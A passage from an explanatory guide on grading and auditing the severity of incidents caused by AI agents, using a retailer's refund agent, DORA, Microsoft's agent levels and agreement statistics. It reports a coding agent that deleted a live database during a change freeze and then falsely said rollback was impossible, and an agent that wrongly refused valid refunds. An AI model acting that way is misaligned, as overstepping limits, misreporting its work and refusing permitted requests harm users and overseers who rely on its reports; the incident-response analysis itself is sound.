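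No level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. A more practical problem for the retailer is that almost everything its agent could plausibly do falls into the bottom two levels, which therefore give little help in deciding whom to call. Refusing 300 refunds of $80 costs customers $24,000, which is Minor, and so is a loss forty times as large. Giving a thief one customer's home address is also Minor at most on the privacy scale. The retailer can use the same method but needs to set its own thresholds.

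The EU's rules for financial firms are closer to the right size. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and similar firms must report major technology incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets thresholds for what counts as major, including these:

- Customers: more than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000
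- Reputation: press coverage, for example, or repeated complaints from different customers
- Time: more than 24 hours in total, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions
- Geography: an impact in at least two EU countries
- Data: a loss that hurts the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements
- Cost: more than €100,000 to the firm, including compensation to customers

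Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the thresholds. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses needs no second threshold. Most firms must also check every month whether smaller incidents with the same apparent cause together count as major. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes DORA as a workable middle way between the EU AI Act's undefined "serious harm" and California's threshold of $1 billion.

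Copying DORA exactly would still fail the refused customers. Suppose the 300 refusals happened over one month, out of 4,000 refund requests, and the retailer treats refunds as a critical service. The incident meets the duration threshold because it lasted more than 24 hours. It falls below the thresholds for customers affected and for cost, because the refusals affect 7.5% of the customers who requested refunds and repaying them costs far less than €100,000. To count as major, it must meet a second threshold, and that depends largely on whether different customers kept complaining. If they believed the agent and didn't complain, the retailer would give the incident a lower grade because nobody had noticed it.

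DORA also measures cost as the firm's own loss. Money that the retailer wrongly keeps is not a cost to the retailer until it has to repay customers, so the retailer's severity scale should count what customers lose.

With those changes, its scale might look like this:

| | Low | Moderate | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers harmed** | 0–9 | 10–99 | 100–999 | 1,000 or more |
| **Customers' total loss** | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$9,999 | $10,000–$99,999 | $100,000 or more |
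| **Data exposed** | Nothing that identifies anyone | Orders or contact details of 1–9 people | The same for 10–999 people, or anyone's password or card details | Any identifiable data of 1,000 people or more |

The incident gets the highest level it reaches in any row. DORA's requirement of two thresholds could leave a €5 million loss ungraded if it met no other threshold, and taking the highest row avoids this. Four more rules cover what the table leaves out:

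- **Duration.** A delay counts as harm if it lasts more than two hours, a limit borrowed from DORA.
- **Reversibility.** If the retailer cannot undo the harm, the level goes up by one. It can repay $80, but it cannot make a stranger forget an address.
- **Continuing harm.** Staff grade the total they expect by the time they can stop it. If the agent is overcharging 40 customers an hour by $5, it has harmed 80 people after two hours, which is Moderate. If nobody can stop it for another 14 hours, it will have harmed 640, so the incident is already High.
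- **Danger.** If anyone may be physically hurt, the level is Critical whatever the numbers. Gomez and colleagues similarly have a short list of events that skip the other tests, modelled on the international rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

These thresholds are invented. A retailer should set its own boundaries where it would want a different response, and check them against a few months of past incidents. If half of those incidents rate as Critical, either the boundaries are too low or the agent is too harmful to keep running.

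Taking the highest row does not account for the combined effect of different kinds of harm. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, two that involved psychological harm and non-consensual fake images scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. Adding the scores would not solve this because, as Mylius explains, a level in one category does not equal the same level in another. The retailer can instead let staff raise a grade if they write down why. One good reason would be that the customers were especially vulnerable, since losing $80 matters more to someone who cannot pay the rent.

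Severity could also be based on what the agent did instead of what happened to people. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 6 for agents that use tools. A reversible change that affects only the user scores 2, an irreversible one scores 3, an effect on someone else scores 4, giving someone new access scores 5, and a chain of increasingly harmful actions scores 6. Staff could apply the scale within minutes because everything they need is in the trace. But the 300 refusals would score 0, since the agent changed nothing, and disclosing one address would score the same as disclosing ten thousand. The scale is therefore useful for an early estimate of how dangerous an action was, but it doesn't replace counting the people harmed.

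### Four events under two rules

The retailer can see how a technical rule differs from a harm rule by grading the same events with both. The technical rule here uses only the parts of Atlassian's definitions about whether the service works.

| Event | Technical rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is down for 40 minutes and then serves everyone who was waiting | SEV 1 | Low |
| The agent refuses 300 valid refunds of $80 without an error | No incident | High |
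| The agent shows one customer's order history to another | No incident | High |
| The agent deletes a test table, which staff restore, but it could also write to the live one | SEV 3 | Low for actual harm, Critical for potential harm |

At 100,000 sessions a month, a 40-minute outage delays about 90 customers. None of them loses money or waits more than two hours, so the harm is Low. But under the technical rule, the outage gets the highest severity because the service is down for everyone.

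The refusals rate High for both the number of customers and the money. The disclosure of the order history starts at Moderate because it affects only one person, but rises to High because the retailer cannot undo it. Neither event gets a grade under the technical rule, because no service stopped working.

The retailer shouldn't discard the technical rule. During the outage, nobody knew it would end after 40 minutes, and an engineer had to start work at once. If the agent had stayed down for a day, more than 3,000 customers would have waited, some with urgent problems. A sensible policy is to call in staff when either rule is met and to record the harm grade once they know what customers lost.

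### When harm and failed safeguards share a scale

The deleted test table has two grades because it did no harm but easily could have. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has levels written for agents, and it handles this differently:

| Level | Definition | Respond within |
|---|---|---|
| **P0 Critical** | The agent caused or is causing harm to people or systems | 1 hour |
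| **P1 High** | The agent got around a policy and could do harm if unchecked | 4 hours |
| **P2 Medium** | The agent behaved abnormally, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours |
| **P3 Low** | A configuration problem that does not affect users | 1 week |

The levels are easy to apply, and each one leads directly to a response. But P0 has no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the definition makes one wrongly refused $80 refund a P0, for which Microsoft's instructions are to shut the agent down immediately and cut it off from the network. A broken kill switch is only P1, even though staff might be unable to shut the agent down and its next mistake could harm thousands of people.

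P2 covers events with "no confirmed harm", but an event may fit that description only because nobody has investigated it. A team could therefore keep its incidents at P2 by not looking for affected customers.

An older set of severity definitions in the AI Incident Database also combines harm with near misses. Its "moderate" level covers both injuries and near-injuries, so the grade alone doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has an LLM judge assess both the actual impact and the theoretical worst case of an agent's errors, but the judge gives each error a single score from 0 to 10.

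Recording two severity grades for each incident helps the response fit. Actual severity is how bad the harm was, and potential severity is how bad it could credibly have been. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, makes a similar distinction. It marks an impact as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence, so a researcher's demonstration against a live product doesn't count as realised.

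### How bad could it have been?

People can imagine almost any event becoming a catastrophe, so assessors need a limit on what they imagine differently when they rate potential severity. A workable rule is to change only what went right by chance and to assume that any tested safeguard would still have worked.

Suppose the retailer's live table holds open orders for 12,000 customers. During a test, the agent deleted the table of dummy orders, using an account that could delete either table. The live orders survived only because the agent's command named the other table, so the potential severity is Critical. If the account had been unable to change the live table, the potential severity would have been Low. It would also have been Low if staff had recently practised restoring the live table and could do it within an hour, because no customer would have waited more than two hours.

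The permission also makes this a near miss and not just a test result. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in a real case. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use like passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual severity 2 to 3 out of 5, and the potential severity 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the flaw.

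An incident from July 2025 shows how the two grades can differ. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state.

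The agent's claim was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SFist (2025) reported that Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination". Anyone who relied on the agent's claim would have recorded a permanent loss, and OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry written by an AI system, describes "permanent data loss". Staff should check the damage in the affected system before they record it.

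Once the data was restored, the actual severity was much lower, though Lemkin had still lost time and some trust in the product. The potential severity was unchanged, because the rollback's success was partly luck (Lemkin had not known it would work) and the agent could still have deleted another live database. Replit's chief executive said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback feature, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes were a reasonable response to the potential severity, and a company that graded only the final loss might not have made them.

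### Why multiplying ranks misleads

A company with many possible faults may want one number for each that combines its severity and likelihood. Engineers in aerospace, car making and medical devices use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this. They list the ways a product could fail and rate each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In a common version, they rate each factor from 1 to 10, multiply the three ratings, and start with the failure that has the highest score. Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA for AI agents, using severity, probability and exposure (how widely the failure spreads) as the three factors.

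Suppose the retailer ranks two possible faults in this way:

| Fault | Severity | Probability | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a customer's address to a stalker | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| The agent quotes the wrong delivery fee | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

The products are equal, but the risks may not be, because ranks give only an order. Multiplying them treats rank 9 as exactly 2.25 times as bad as rank 4, when the ranks show only that it is worse. If the retailer relabelled its worst severity as 10 instead of 9, the first product would rise to 40 and the stalker would come first, although neither fault had changed.

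With real quantities the tie disappears. Suppose severity 9 means a harm of $500,000 per person and severity 4 means $500. Probability 2 means a 1 in 10,000 chance each month and probability 3 means 1 in 1,000. Exposure 2 means 10 people and exposure 3 means 100. The expected monthly harm is then:

*address: $500,000 × 1/10,000 × 10 = $500*

*delivery fee: $500 × 1/1,000 × 100 = $50*

The first risk is ten times as large. Other quantities could fit the same ranks and reverse the order, and the product would still be 36. Multiplying is fine if the retailer can estimate the quantities themselves. Otherwise, it should keep the ranks separate and look at severity first, so that it never overlooks a fault that could hurt someone just because the fault is unlikely.

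Probability helps the retailer choose which possible faults to prevent, but once the agent has given out the address, it makes no sense to lower the severity grade just because the event was unlikely.

### Less to review is not better grading

Boston and colleagues used severity alone in their test on artificial audit documents because they had no realistic data on probability or exposure. They took four severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, and assigned a response to each. Catastrophic failures (L1) halt the automated work, critical ones (L2) need human review before anyone relies on the result, marginal ones (L3) are sampled periodically, and negligible ones (L4) are handled automatically.

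The agent checked 120 sets of documents, 100 of which came in two versions, one clean and one with a single planted error. The resulting 220 runs produced 10,453 findings. All 10,210 L3 findings went to automatic tracking and all 243 L2 findings went to people, so people had to read only about one in 43 findings.

This does not show that the grades were right. The researchers had assigned a severity to each monitor in advance, so a finding's grade depended on which monitor had raised it and not on what had gone wrong in that run. Of the 243 findings for people, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files created by a Mac, which made one monitor report missing documents in every run. Only the other 23 could have reflected a real fault in the agent.

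More important, Boston and colleagues found that the monitors reacted the same way to runs with a planted error and runs without one. The agent had been treating every document as an invoice, which produced so many findings that they hid any effect of the planted errors. The monitoring usefully revealed that defect, and the researchers argue that a company should repair such defects before it tries to detect individual errors. But the test could not show whether a serious error would get a serious grade, because the monitors never distinguished the planted errors.

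Picking 243 findings at random would have reduced the reading by the same amount. If a supplier tells the retailer that its product cuts review by 97%, the retailer should ask how many serious incidents were among the findings nobody read.

### What each level sets in motion

The Financial Stability Board, or FSB, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a common format for incident reports in 2025. It defines six levels by the response they require. At the "low" level, for instance, the affected department can manage alone, and at "medium" the firm activates its crisis arrangements. This makes reports from different firms easier to compare. But a firm that overlooked a serious incident and did nothing would report it as minor. The retailer should therefore grade the harm first and look up the response afterwards:

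| Level | Whom to call | The agent | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Team that runs the agent, by ticket within a week | Keeps running | Staff put right the known cases |
| **Moderate** | The same team, within 24 hours | Human staff check the affected decisions | Staff search for other cases within a week |
| **High** | On-call engineer and complaints manager, within 4 hours | Loses the affected task or tool | The search starts the same day, and nobody has to file a claim |
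| **Critical** | The same people, a director and the legal team, within 1 hour | Stops, unless stopping it would do more harm | Staff first contact anyone in danger |

The time limits come from Microsoft's levels. Potential severity should determine what happens to the agent, and actual severity should determine what is done for customers. The higher of the two determines whom to call. After the agent deletes the test table of dummy orders, there are no customers to contact. An engineer and a director still get a call within the hour because, until someone removes the permission, the agent could delete the live table too.

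How an agent is restricted should depend on what it was doing wrong. For P1 incidents, Microsoft suggests a read-only mode if one is available, in which the agent can look things up but not change them. This would suit an agent that was paying refunds to thieves, but it would make the coat incident worse, because the agent could no longer pay even the refunds it had correctly approved. Stopping the agent completely would also leave about 140 customers an hour without its help. The retailer needs to take away the agent's power to refuse refunds, so that the agent can go on approving them while every refusal goes to human staff.

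Staff can find the customers by running the nightly comparison with the returns policy on all the decision records since the fault began. The retailer should then pay each person the $80 without waiting for a complaint. If the retailer has deleted some of the records, it can write to everyone who bought something in November or December and was refused a refund. The customer whose order history was disclosed needs information rather than repayment. She has to know what the other person saw to decide whether she is at risk.

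The first grade will often be wrong, because staff set it when they know least. They should review it:

- when the estimated number of customers or the loss crosses a threshold
- when they discover a new kind of harm, such as exposed data in what looked like a refund problem
- when someone confirms or disproves an important assumption, such as whether a backup works
- at a fixed interval even if nothing seems to have changed, for example every four hours for Critical, daily for High and weekly for the rest

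The coat incident would begin as Low, with one customer and $80. It would become High when the search of old records reached the hundredth customer.

Anyone should be able to raise an incident's severity grade, but lowering it should require evidence and a second person's agreement, because lowering it carries more risk. The FSB expects a firm's final report to give the highest severity the incident reached. Legal reporting deadlines don't change when the grade does.

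### Choosing a grade in doubt

Staff often have to choose a response before they know what happened. Suppose a customer tells a clerk that the chat showed her "somebody else's parcel". She may have seen an old order of her own, which would be Low severity, or another customer's history, which would be High.

Either choice can be a mistake. Let *C_over* be the cost of a severe response to an incident that turns out to be minor, and *C_under* the cost of a minor response to one that turns out to be severe. If *p* is the probability that the incident is severe, the expected costs are:

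*treat as severe: (1 − p) × C_over*

*treat as minor: p × C_under*

The severe response is cheaper when *p × C_under* is greater than *(1 − p) × C_over*, which gives this rule:

*treat as severe if p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)*

Suppose an unnecessary severe response costs $1,000 in staff time and lost service. Leaving a real disclosure in the queue for a week costs $20,000, mostly because the agent keeps showing people the wrong records. The threshold for a severe response is then a 1,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 5%, chance that the disclosure is real. If staff think there is a 10% chance that the customer saw someone else's order, the expected cost is $900 for a severe response and $2,000 for a minor one. They should treat the report as High even though it is probably harmless.

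*C_under* has to include the customers' losses. If the retailer counted only its own costs, a slow response to wrongful refusals might appear to cost it nothing, because it keeps the money in the meantime. The threshold would then be close to 100%, and staff would rarely treat a doubtful refusal as severe.

A 5% threshold can save the retailer money even if most of the responses it triggers are unnecessary. Suppose 40 doubtful reports a month pass the threshold and 4 of them are really severe. The 36 unnecessary responses cost $36,000, at $1,000 each, while neglecting the 4 severe reports would cost $80,000. But the $1,000 estimate is too low if the workload tires staff, because they work more slowly, may start to ignore calls, and respond late to other reports. If the true cost of an unnecessary response is $5,000, the threshold rises to 20%. The retailer should recalculate the threshold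 when the workload changes.

A quick check can also prevent most of the unnecessary responses. Microsoft allows 15 minutes for classifying an incident, enough time to open the trace and see whose order the agent displayed. If the check costs $20 a report and clears 30 of the 40, only 10 full responses remain, including the 4 that matter. The 40 checks and 6 unnecessary responses cost $6,800, compared with $36,000 for the unnecessary responses without the check. During the check, staff should treat the report as High, which means keeping the trace and stopping the agent from showing order histories.

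Staff who follow this rule will not always choose the severe response. If the customer adds that the parcel had her own name on it, and the chance of a disclosure falls to 2%, the severe response has an expected cost of $980 and the minor one $400, so the report can wait for the weekly ticket.

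## How can an organisation tell whether its grades are correct?

On 9 January, two of the retailer's employees separately grade the coat incident. The record lists one customer and a loss of $80, so both choose Low. Their grades are consistent, meaning that different people gave the same incident the same level. They are also wrong, because the fault harmed about 270 customers before staff repaired it, which is High under the retailer's rules. A grade is correct only if it matches the harm that someone later establishes.

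Consistency is easier to check than correctness, because a second person only has to read and grade the same record. If the two grades differ, at least one must be wrong, but if they match, the retailer still has to find out what happened to its customers to know whether the grades are right.

### How much agreement is due to chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by chance, and will do so very often if nearly all incidents are minor. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewed prisoners' medical cases and agreed on whether there was avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 comparisons, but harm was so rare that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

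Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The doctors' kappa was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

### A regrading audit

Suppose the retailer recorded 200 incidents last year and asks a panel of two people to grade them again. The panel sees the facts that staff had established by the time each incident closed. It doesn't see the first grade, or anything that would reveal it, such as a note that someone called a director. Each member grades alone, and the two then settle their differences. Counting High and Critical as severe, the results are:

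| | Staff: severe | Staff: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: severe** | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| **Panel: not severe** | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

*observed agreement = (24 + 144) ÷ 200 = 84%*

*chance agreement = (30/200 × 50/200) + (170/200 × 150/200) = 67.5%*

*kappa = (0.84 − 0.675) ÷ (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.51*

*severe incidents under-classified = 26 ÷ 50 = 52%*

Staff graded 52% of the severe incidents too low, so those incidents got a slower and smaller response than the rules require. That percentage is imprecise because there were only 50 severe incidents (the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 66%), but even 38% would be a serious problem. The overall figures don't show this problem. A manager who saw only the 84% would probably be satisfied, and a kappa of 0.51 counts as moderate agreement on the scale that researchers usually use.

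Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors. If staff had graded 26 minor incidents too high and 6 severe ones too low, agreement and kappa would be the same, but under-classification would be 6 out of 30, or 20%. The retailer should always report the under-classified share as well.

Hiding the first grade matters because people tend to follow an answer they have seen. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes a reviewer who sorted 1,200 AI incidents into categories, saw the answers of three language models, and then made a final decision. The reviewer's first answer differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final answer differed in only 46% (553 cases). So the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. Nobody can tell from the final labels whether the models were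 right or the reviewer simply deferred to them.

The panel also has to settle disputed cases rather than drop them. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, two annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 cases. After another person decided those, the share judged harmful rose from 17.5% to 23.6%.

### Counting large errors more heavily

The table above treats a Critical incident graded Low as no worse than a High one graded Moderate. The panel's results for all four levels show the difference:

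| | Staff: Low | Staff: Moderate | Staff: High | Staff: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: Low** | 88 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| **Panel: Moderate** | 15 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| **Panel: High** | 8 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| **Panel: Critical** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the grades. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the number of levels between them, so an error of one level costs 1, two levels cost 4 and three levels cost 9:

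*weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalties ÷ penalties expected by chance)*

Staff were one level out in 50 cases, two levels out in 12, and three levels out in 1, so the penalties add up to 50 + 48 + 9 = 107. The total expected by chance is about 306, which makes the weighted kappa 0.65. Without weights, the kappa for the same four levels is 0.49.

The same audit therefore gives 0.49, 0.51 or 0.65, depending on how the analyst groups and weights the levels. A supplier who wanted to impress the retailer could report 0.65, which counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale, even though staff recognised only 3 of the 10 Critical incidents.

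To find out why staff went wrong, the panel can also grade each record as it stood on the first day, before it sees the later facts. For example, if the panel chooses the same low grade as staff in 16 of the 26 under-classified cases, staff applied the rules properly in those 16 but needed better information sooner. In the other 10, they had the facts and misapplied the rules, so more training would help only with those.

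### Events that nobody graded

The 200 incidents include only events that someone recognised as incidents. An employee who dismisses an alert or closes a complaint as routine in effect grades it below Low, which can be the worst under-classification. An audit that omits these events will make the grading look better than it is.

Suppose staff dismissed 2,000 alerts and closed 1,000 complaints last year without opening an incident. The panel reads 150 of these at random and finds that 3, or 2%, were severe, which suggests about 60 among the 3,000. The retailer would then have had about 110 severe events. Staff graded only 24 of them as severe and gave the other 78% too low a grade or none. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, but even the low end is higher than the 52% from the recorded incidents.

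Some evidence from health care suggests that closed complaints are worth reading. As a check on its coding, *Getting the whole story* compared what patients and staff had reported about unsafe care in 35 randomly selected complaints. Of the 127 events found, patients reported 108 and staff reported 60; 41 were reported by both. Staff left out 67 events, or about half. The sample included only complaints, so it doesn't measure harm to patients who never complained.

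The panel should read the clerk's notes as well as the code used to close the case. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, reviewers changed a report's severity grade when its free text described harm to a patient or family. A clerk at the retailer might close a case as "refund paid" but mention in the notes that the customer had seen a stranger's address.

### How well people agree

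The highest published agreement figures are for an incident's cause or type, so they may be less reassuring than they look. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) used four root causes to classify serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted AI failures into six classes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified the harms and causes in 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. All three studies worked from written records.

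Studies of severity itself are less encouraging. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts each rated ten AI incidents on ten kinds of harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues asked 287 Korean nurses to grade nine invented hospital incidents. *Getting the whole story* and *DisaBench* also measured agreement on severity.

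Some of these studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can measure agreement among more than two people. Its usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | Failure class | 20 incidents | kappa 1.00 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause | 31 incidents | kappa 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents | alpha 0.73 |
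| Jiao and colleagues | Cause | 150 incidents | alpha 0.67 |
| *Getting the whole story* | **Severity** of harm to patients | 101 reports | weighted kappa 0.63 |
| *DisaBench* | **Severity** of harmful prompts | Four people's ratings | alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| MIT | **Severity** of AI incidents | 100 ratings of 10 incidents | weighted kappa 0.31 |
| Lee and colleagues | **Severity** of hospital incidents | 9 scenarios | kappa 0.21 |

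The rows are only roughly comparable, because kappa depends on the number of options, the weights and how common each answer is. *DisaBench* provides a better comparison within a single study, in which annotators agreed more on whether a prompt was harmful (alpha 0.63) than on how severe the harm was.

The two highest figures are also less reliable than they look. Perfect agreement on 20 incidents is still compatible with people disagreeing on up to 14% of cases. Bajaj discloses that the outside annotator had written one of the studies the paper discusses. Bajaj also assigned the severity labels alone, and nobody checked them. In the Microsoft study, one more disagreement among the 31 incidents would have lowered kappa by about 0.06. Under that study's rulebook, engineers also had to pick whichever cause appeared first in the summary if an incident had several. This rule makes people agree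 even when the first cause mentioned is not the main one.

Jiao and colleagues also had people mark the incidents where they were judging a plausible worst case because they could not confirm from the report that harm had fully occurred. Agreement was lower than on the other two questions (kappa 0.58). The retailer should expect similar disagreement about potential severity.

People can grade the same error very differently. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm and 103 chose the top level, which is for errors that may have contributed to a death.

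The same person may also grade the same case differently at different times. Security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10, and each score falls into a level from None to Critical. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. 68% of the 59 gave a different severity rating. Each person rated several flaws, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower.

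The two studies point to different remedies. Lee and colleagues suggest that the nurses lacked training in assessing harm. But 283 of the 287 had already had patient safety training, mostly through lectures and brochures, and only 40 had discussed cases. Wunder and colleagues found that problematic criteria affected correct scoring more than the evaluators' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of them had never read. If that also holds for the retailer, it should rewrite its unclear criteria before it trains anyone.

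None of these studies tested severity grades for incidents that AI agents caused. MIT's comes closest, but it covers only ten incidents. So the retailer can't use their figures and has to measure its own.

### What a vote among language models can correct

A panel is slow, so a company may prefer to have LLMs classify its incidents. In Lambros and Wilson's study, three LLMs sorted 6,639 incidents by majority vote into 20 kinds of security risk, or marked them as outside the list. In some categories, 93% of the incidents the models put there belonged there, but in the worst category only 13% did.

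The reviewer who overrode the consensus in 46% of the checked cases was one of the study's authors, and no one else repeated the review. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories. For instance, a deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of them.

The collection contained 6,297 technical security reports and 342 reports of harm, which read more like news stories. The direct checks of precision covered only security reports, so nobody measured whether the models did worse on the harm reports. This is the more important gap for the retailer, because its complaints resemble news stories more than security advisories.

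A majority vote among models helps when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so the two extra models add cost without improving accuracy.

Models are likely to make the same error when they all read the same incomplete record. Three models that read "one customer, $80" will probably all vote Low on the coat incident, and their agreement will look like confidence. A vote also can't fix a vague rule or produce an answer that none of the models can give. About 38% of the checked incidents belonged "outside the list", but Lambros and Wilson's base classifier never used that option, so three copies of it would have misclassified all of those incidents.

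In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several LLMs score more than 31,000 software vulnerabilities. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that the models tended to make errors on the same vulnerabilities, and vague descriptions seemed to be a cause.

Detailed definitions make models more consistent. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three recent LLMs given the same written definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators. Mengesha and colleagues likewise found that one LLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another when deciding whether incidents matched a question, though they call this only a sanity check. Both results measure consistency, which doesn't establish that the grades are correct.

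### How LLMs grade severity

Feng and colleagues tested severity more directly by giving eight LLMs 240 real reports of software flaws and comparing the models' scores with those that the reporter and the vendor had agreed on. With the best instructions, the models chose the right severity level 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Most of the wrong ratings were too high. When the instructions included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than 1 of the 25 Low reports.

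These were older models, but the reasons for their errors still matter. The models treated harm that a report said *could* happen as harm that had happened, and they assumed the worst case when facts were missing. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to damage, while a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists, and reports rarely contain that evidence.

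The researchers also tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. The model scored the flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. After the researchers restructured the report to separate the reporter's claims from the test results, the score fell to 4.2. The flaw already had two official scores, 8.1 and 3.5, so it isn't obvious which one a model should match.

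MIT compared eight LLMs with its two experts. On severity, several models matched the experts' final joint answers at least as closely as the experts had matched each other. This comparison favours the models, because joint answers are less erratic than one person's, and each expert would probably also have matched the joint answers more closely than the other expert's. MIT also rewrote its instructions for classifying incidents under the EU AI Act and tested them on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. On that task, 57% of the models' errors were too low, so LLMs don't always grade too high.

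The retailer could still use an LLM to find incidents that staff graded too low. It should first test the model on its audited incidents, using 100 to improve the model's instructions and the other 100 to measure the result. If the model almost never grades an incident Low, as in Feng and colleagues' test, it will flag nearly every incident that staff graded Low, and the panel will save no time.

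The model also shouldn't choose the level. Feng and colleagues recommend that the model assess the facts and ordinary software calculate the score, because some models assessed the facts correctly but then miscalculated. At the retailer, an LLM could extract the number of customers, the loss and the data exposed, and a program could look up the level. If the level is wrong, staff can see which fact was wrong.

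### Why staff choose the wrong grade

At the start of almost any incident, responders can't tell a routine problem from a threat to the company's survival, according to *What does the term severity mean* by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies how companies handle software incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that incident processes have to cope with doubt about severity and the extent of harm.

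Vague criteria add to this. If a rule makes an incident High when it affects "many customers", an engineer may take that to mean thousands and a complaints clerk may take it to mean ten. *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types*, from the software monitoring company Honeycomb, describes how departments share the same levels but use them for different purposes. Honeycomb switched to classifying incidents by type. The retailer can't classify by type alone, because two wrongful refusals and two thousand are the same type of incident.

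Staff may also have reasons to avoid a high grade. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, a severity level can determine whether a company owes its clients a credit, whether a team must hold a formal review, and how closely senior managers examine the team's work. If the firm that supplies the retailer's agent had to pay for every High incident and also set the grades, it would gain by choosing Moderate. Incentives can also push grades up, since a manager who wants more staff can cite serious incidents to justify the request.

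These are practitioners' observations, with no count of how many grades such pressures change. In the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, how long an incident lasted did not correlate with how severe it was. A manager therefore can't use duration to check a grade. Unreliable grades could have hidden a link, but the data don't show whether they did.

The retailer can look for signs of pressure in its own records. The High level begins at 100 customers, and without pressure there should be about as many incidents just below that number as just above it. If staff recorded 14 incidents that affected 90 to 99 customers and only 2 that affected 100 to 109, someone may be stopping the search early or adjusting the count.

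It can also weaken the incentive by reviewing some incidents chosen at random from all levels, so that a Low grade no longer guarantees that a team will avoid a review. Teams will then spend time on some trivial incidents, but they will also review near misses. Adaptive Capacity Labs warns that companies ignore near misses when only harm to customers leads to a review.

### Remedies and their costs

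The retailer already regrades open incidents at fixed intervals. It should add one more regrading about 30 days after an incident closes, because bank disputes and complaints can arrive weeks later. At 15 minutes each, 200 incidents a year would take 50 hours. This regrading can show that more customers are owed money, though it comes too late to speed up the first response.

Adding a second grader from outside the responsible team would take about another 50 hours. This person should have no stake in the result and should start only after the response has begun. The higher grade should apply until the two graders agree. Outsiders know less about the system and aren't automatically right. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that different types of organisation score software flaws differently, which shows that the grader's position matters but not whose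 scores are correct. In the prison study, family doctors often reported avoidable harm where the research team saw poor care that had harmed nobody. When the retailer's two graders disagree, they should therefore check the facts rather than automatically defer to either grader.

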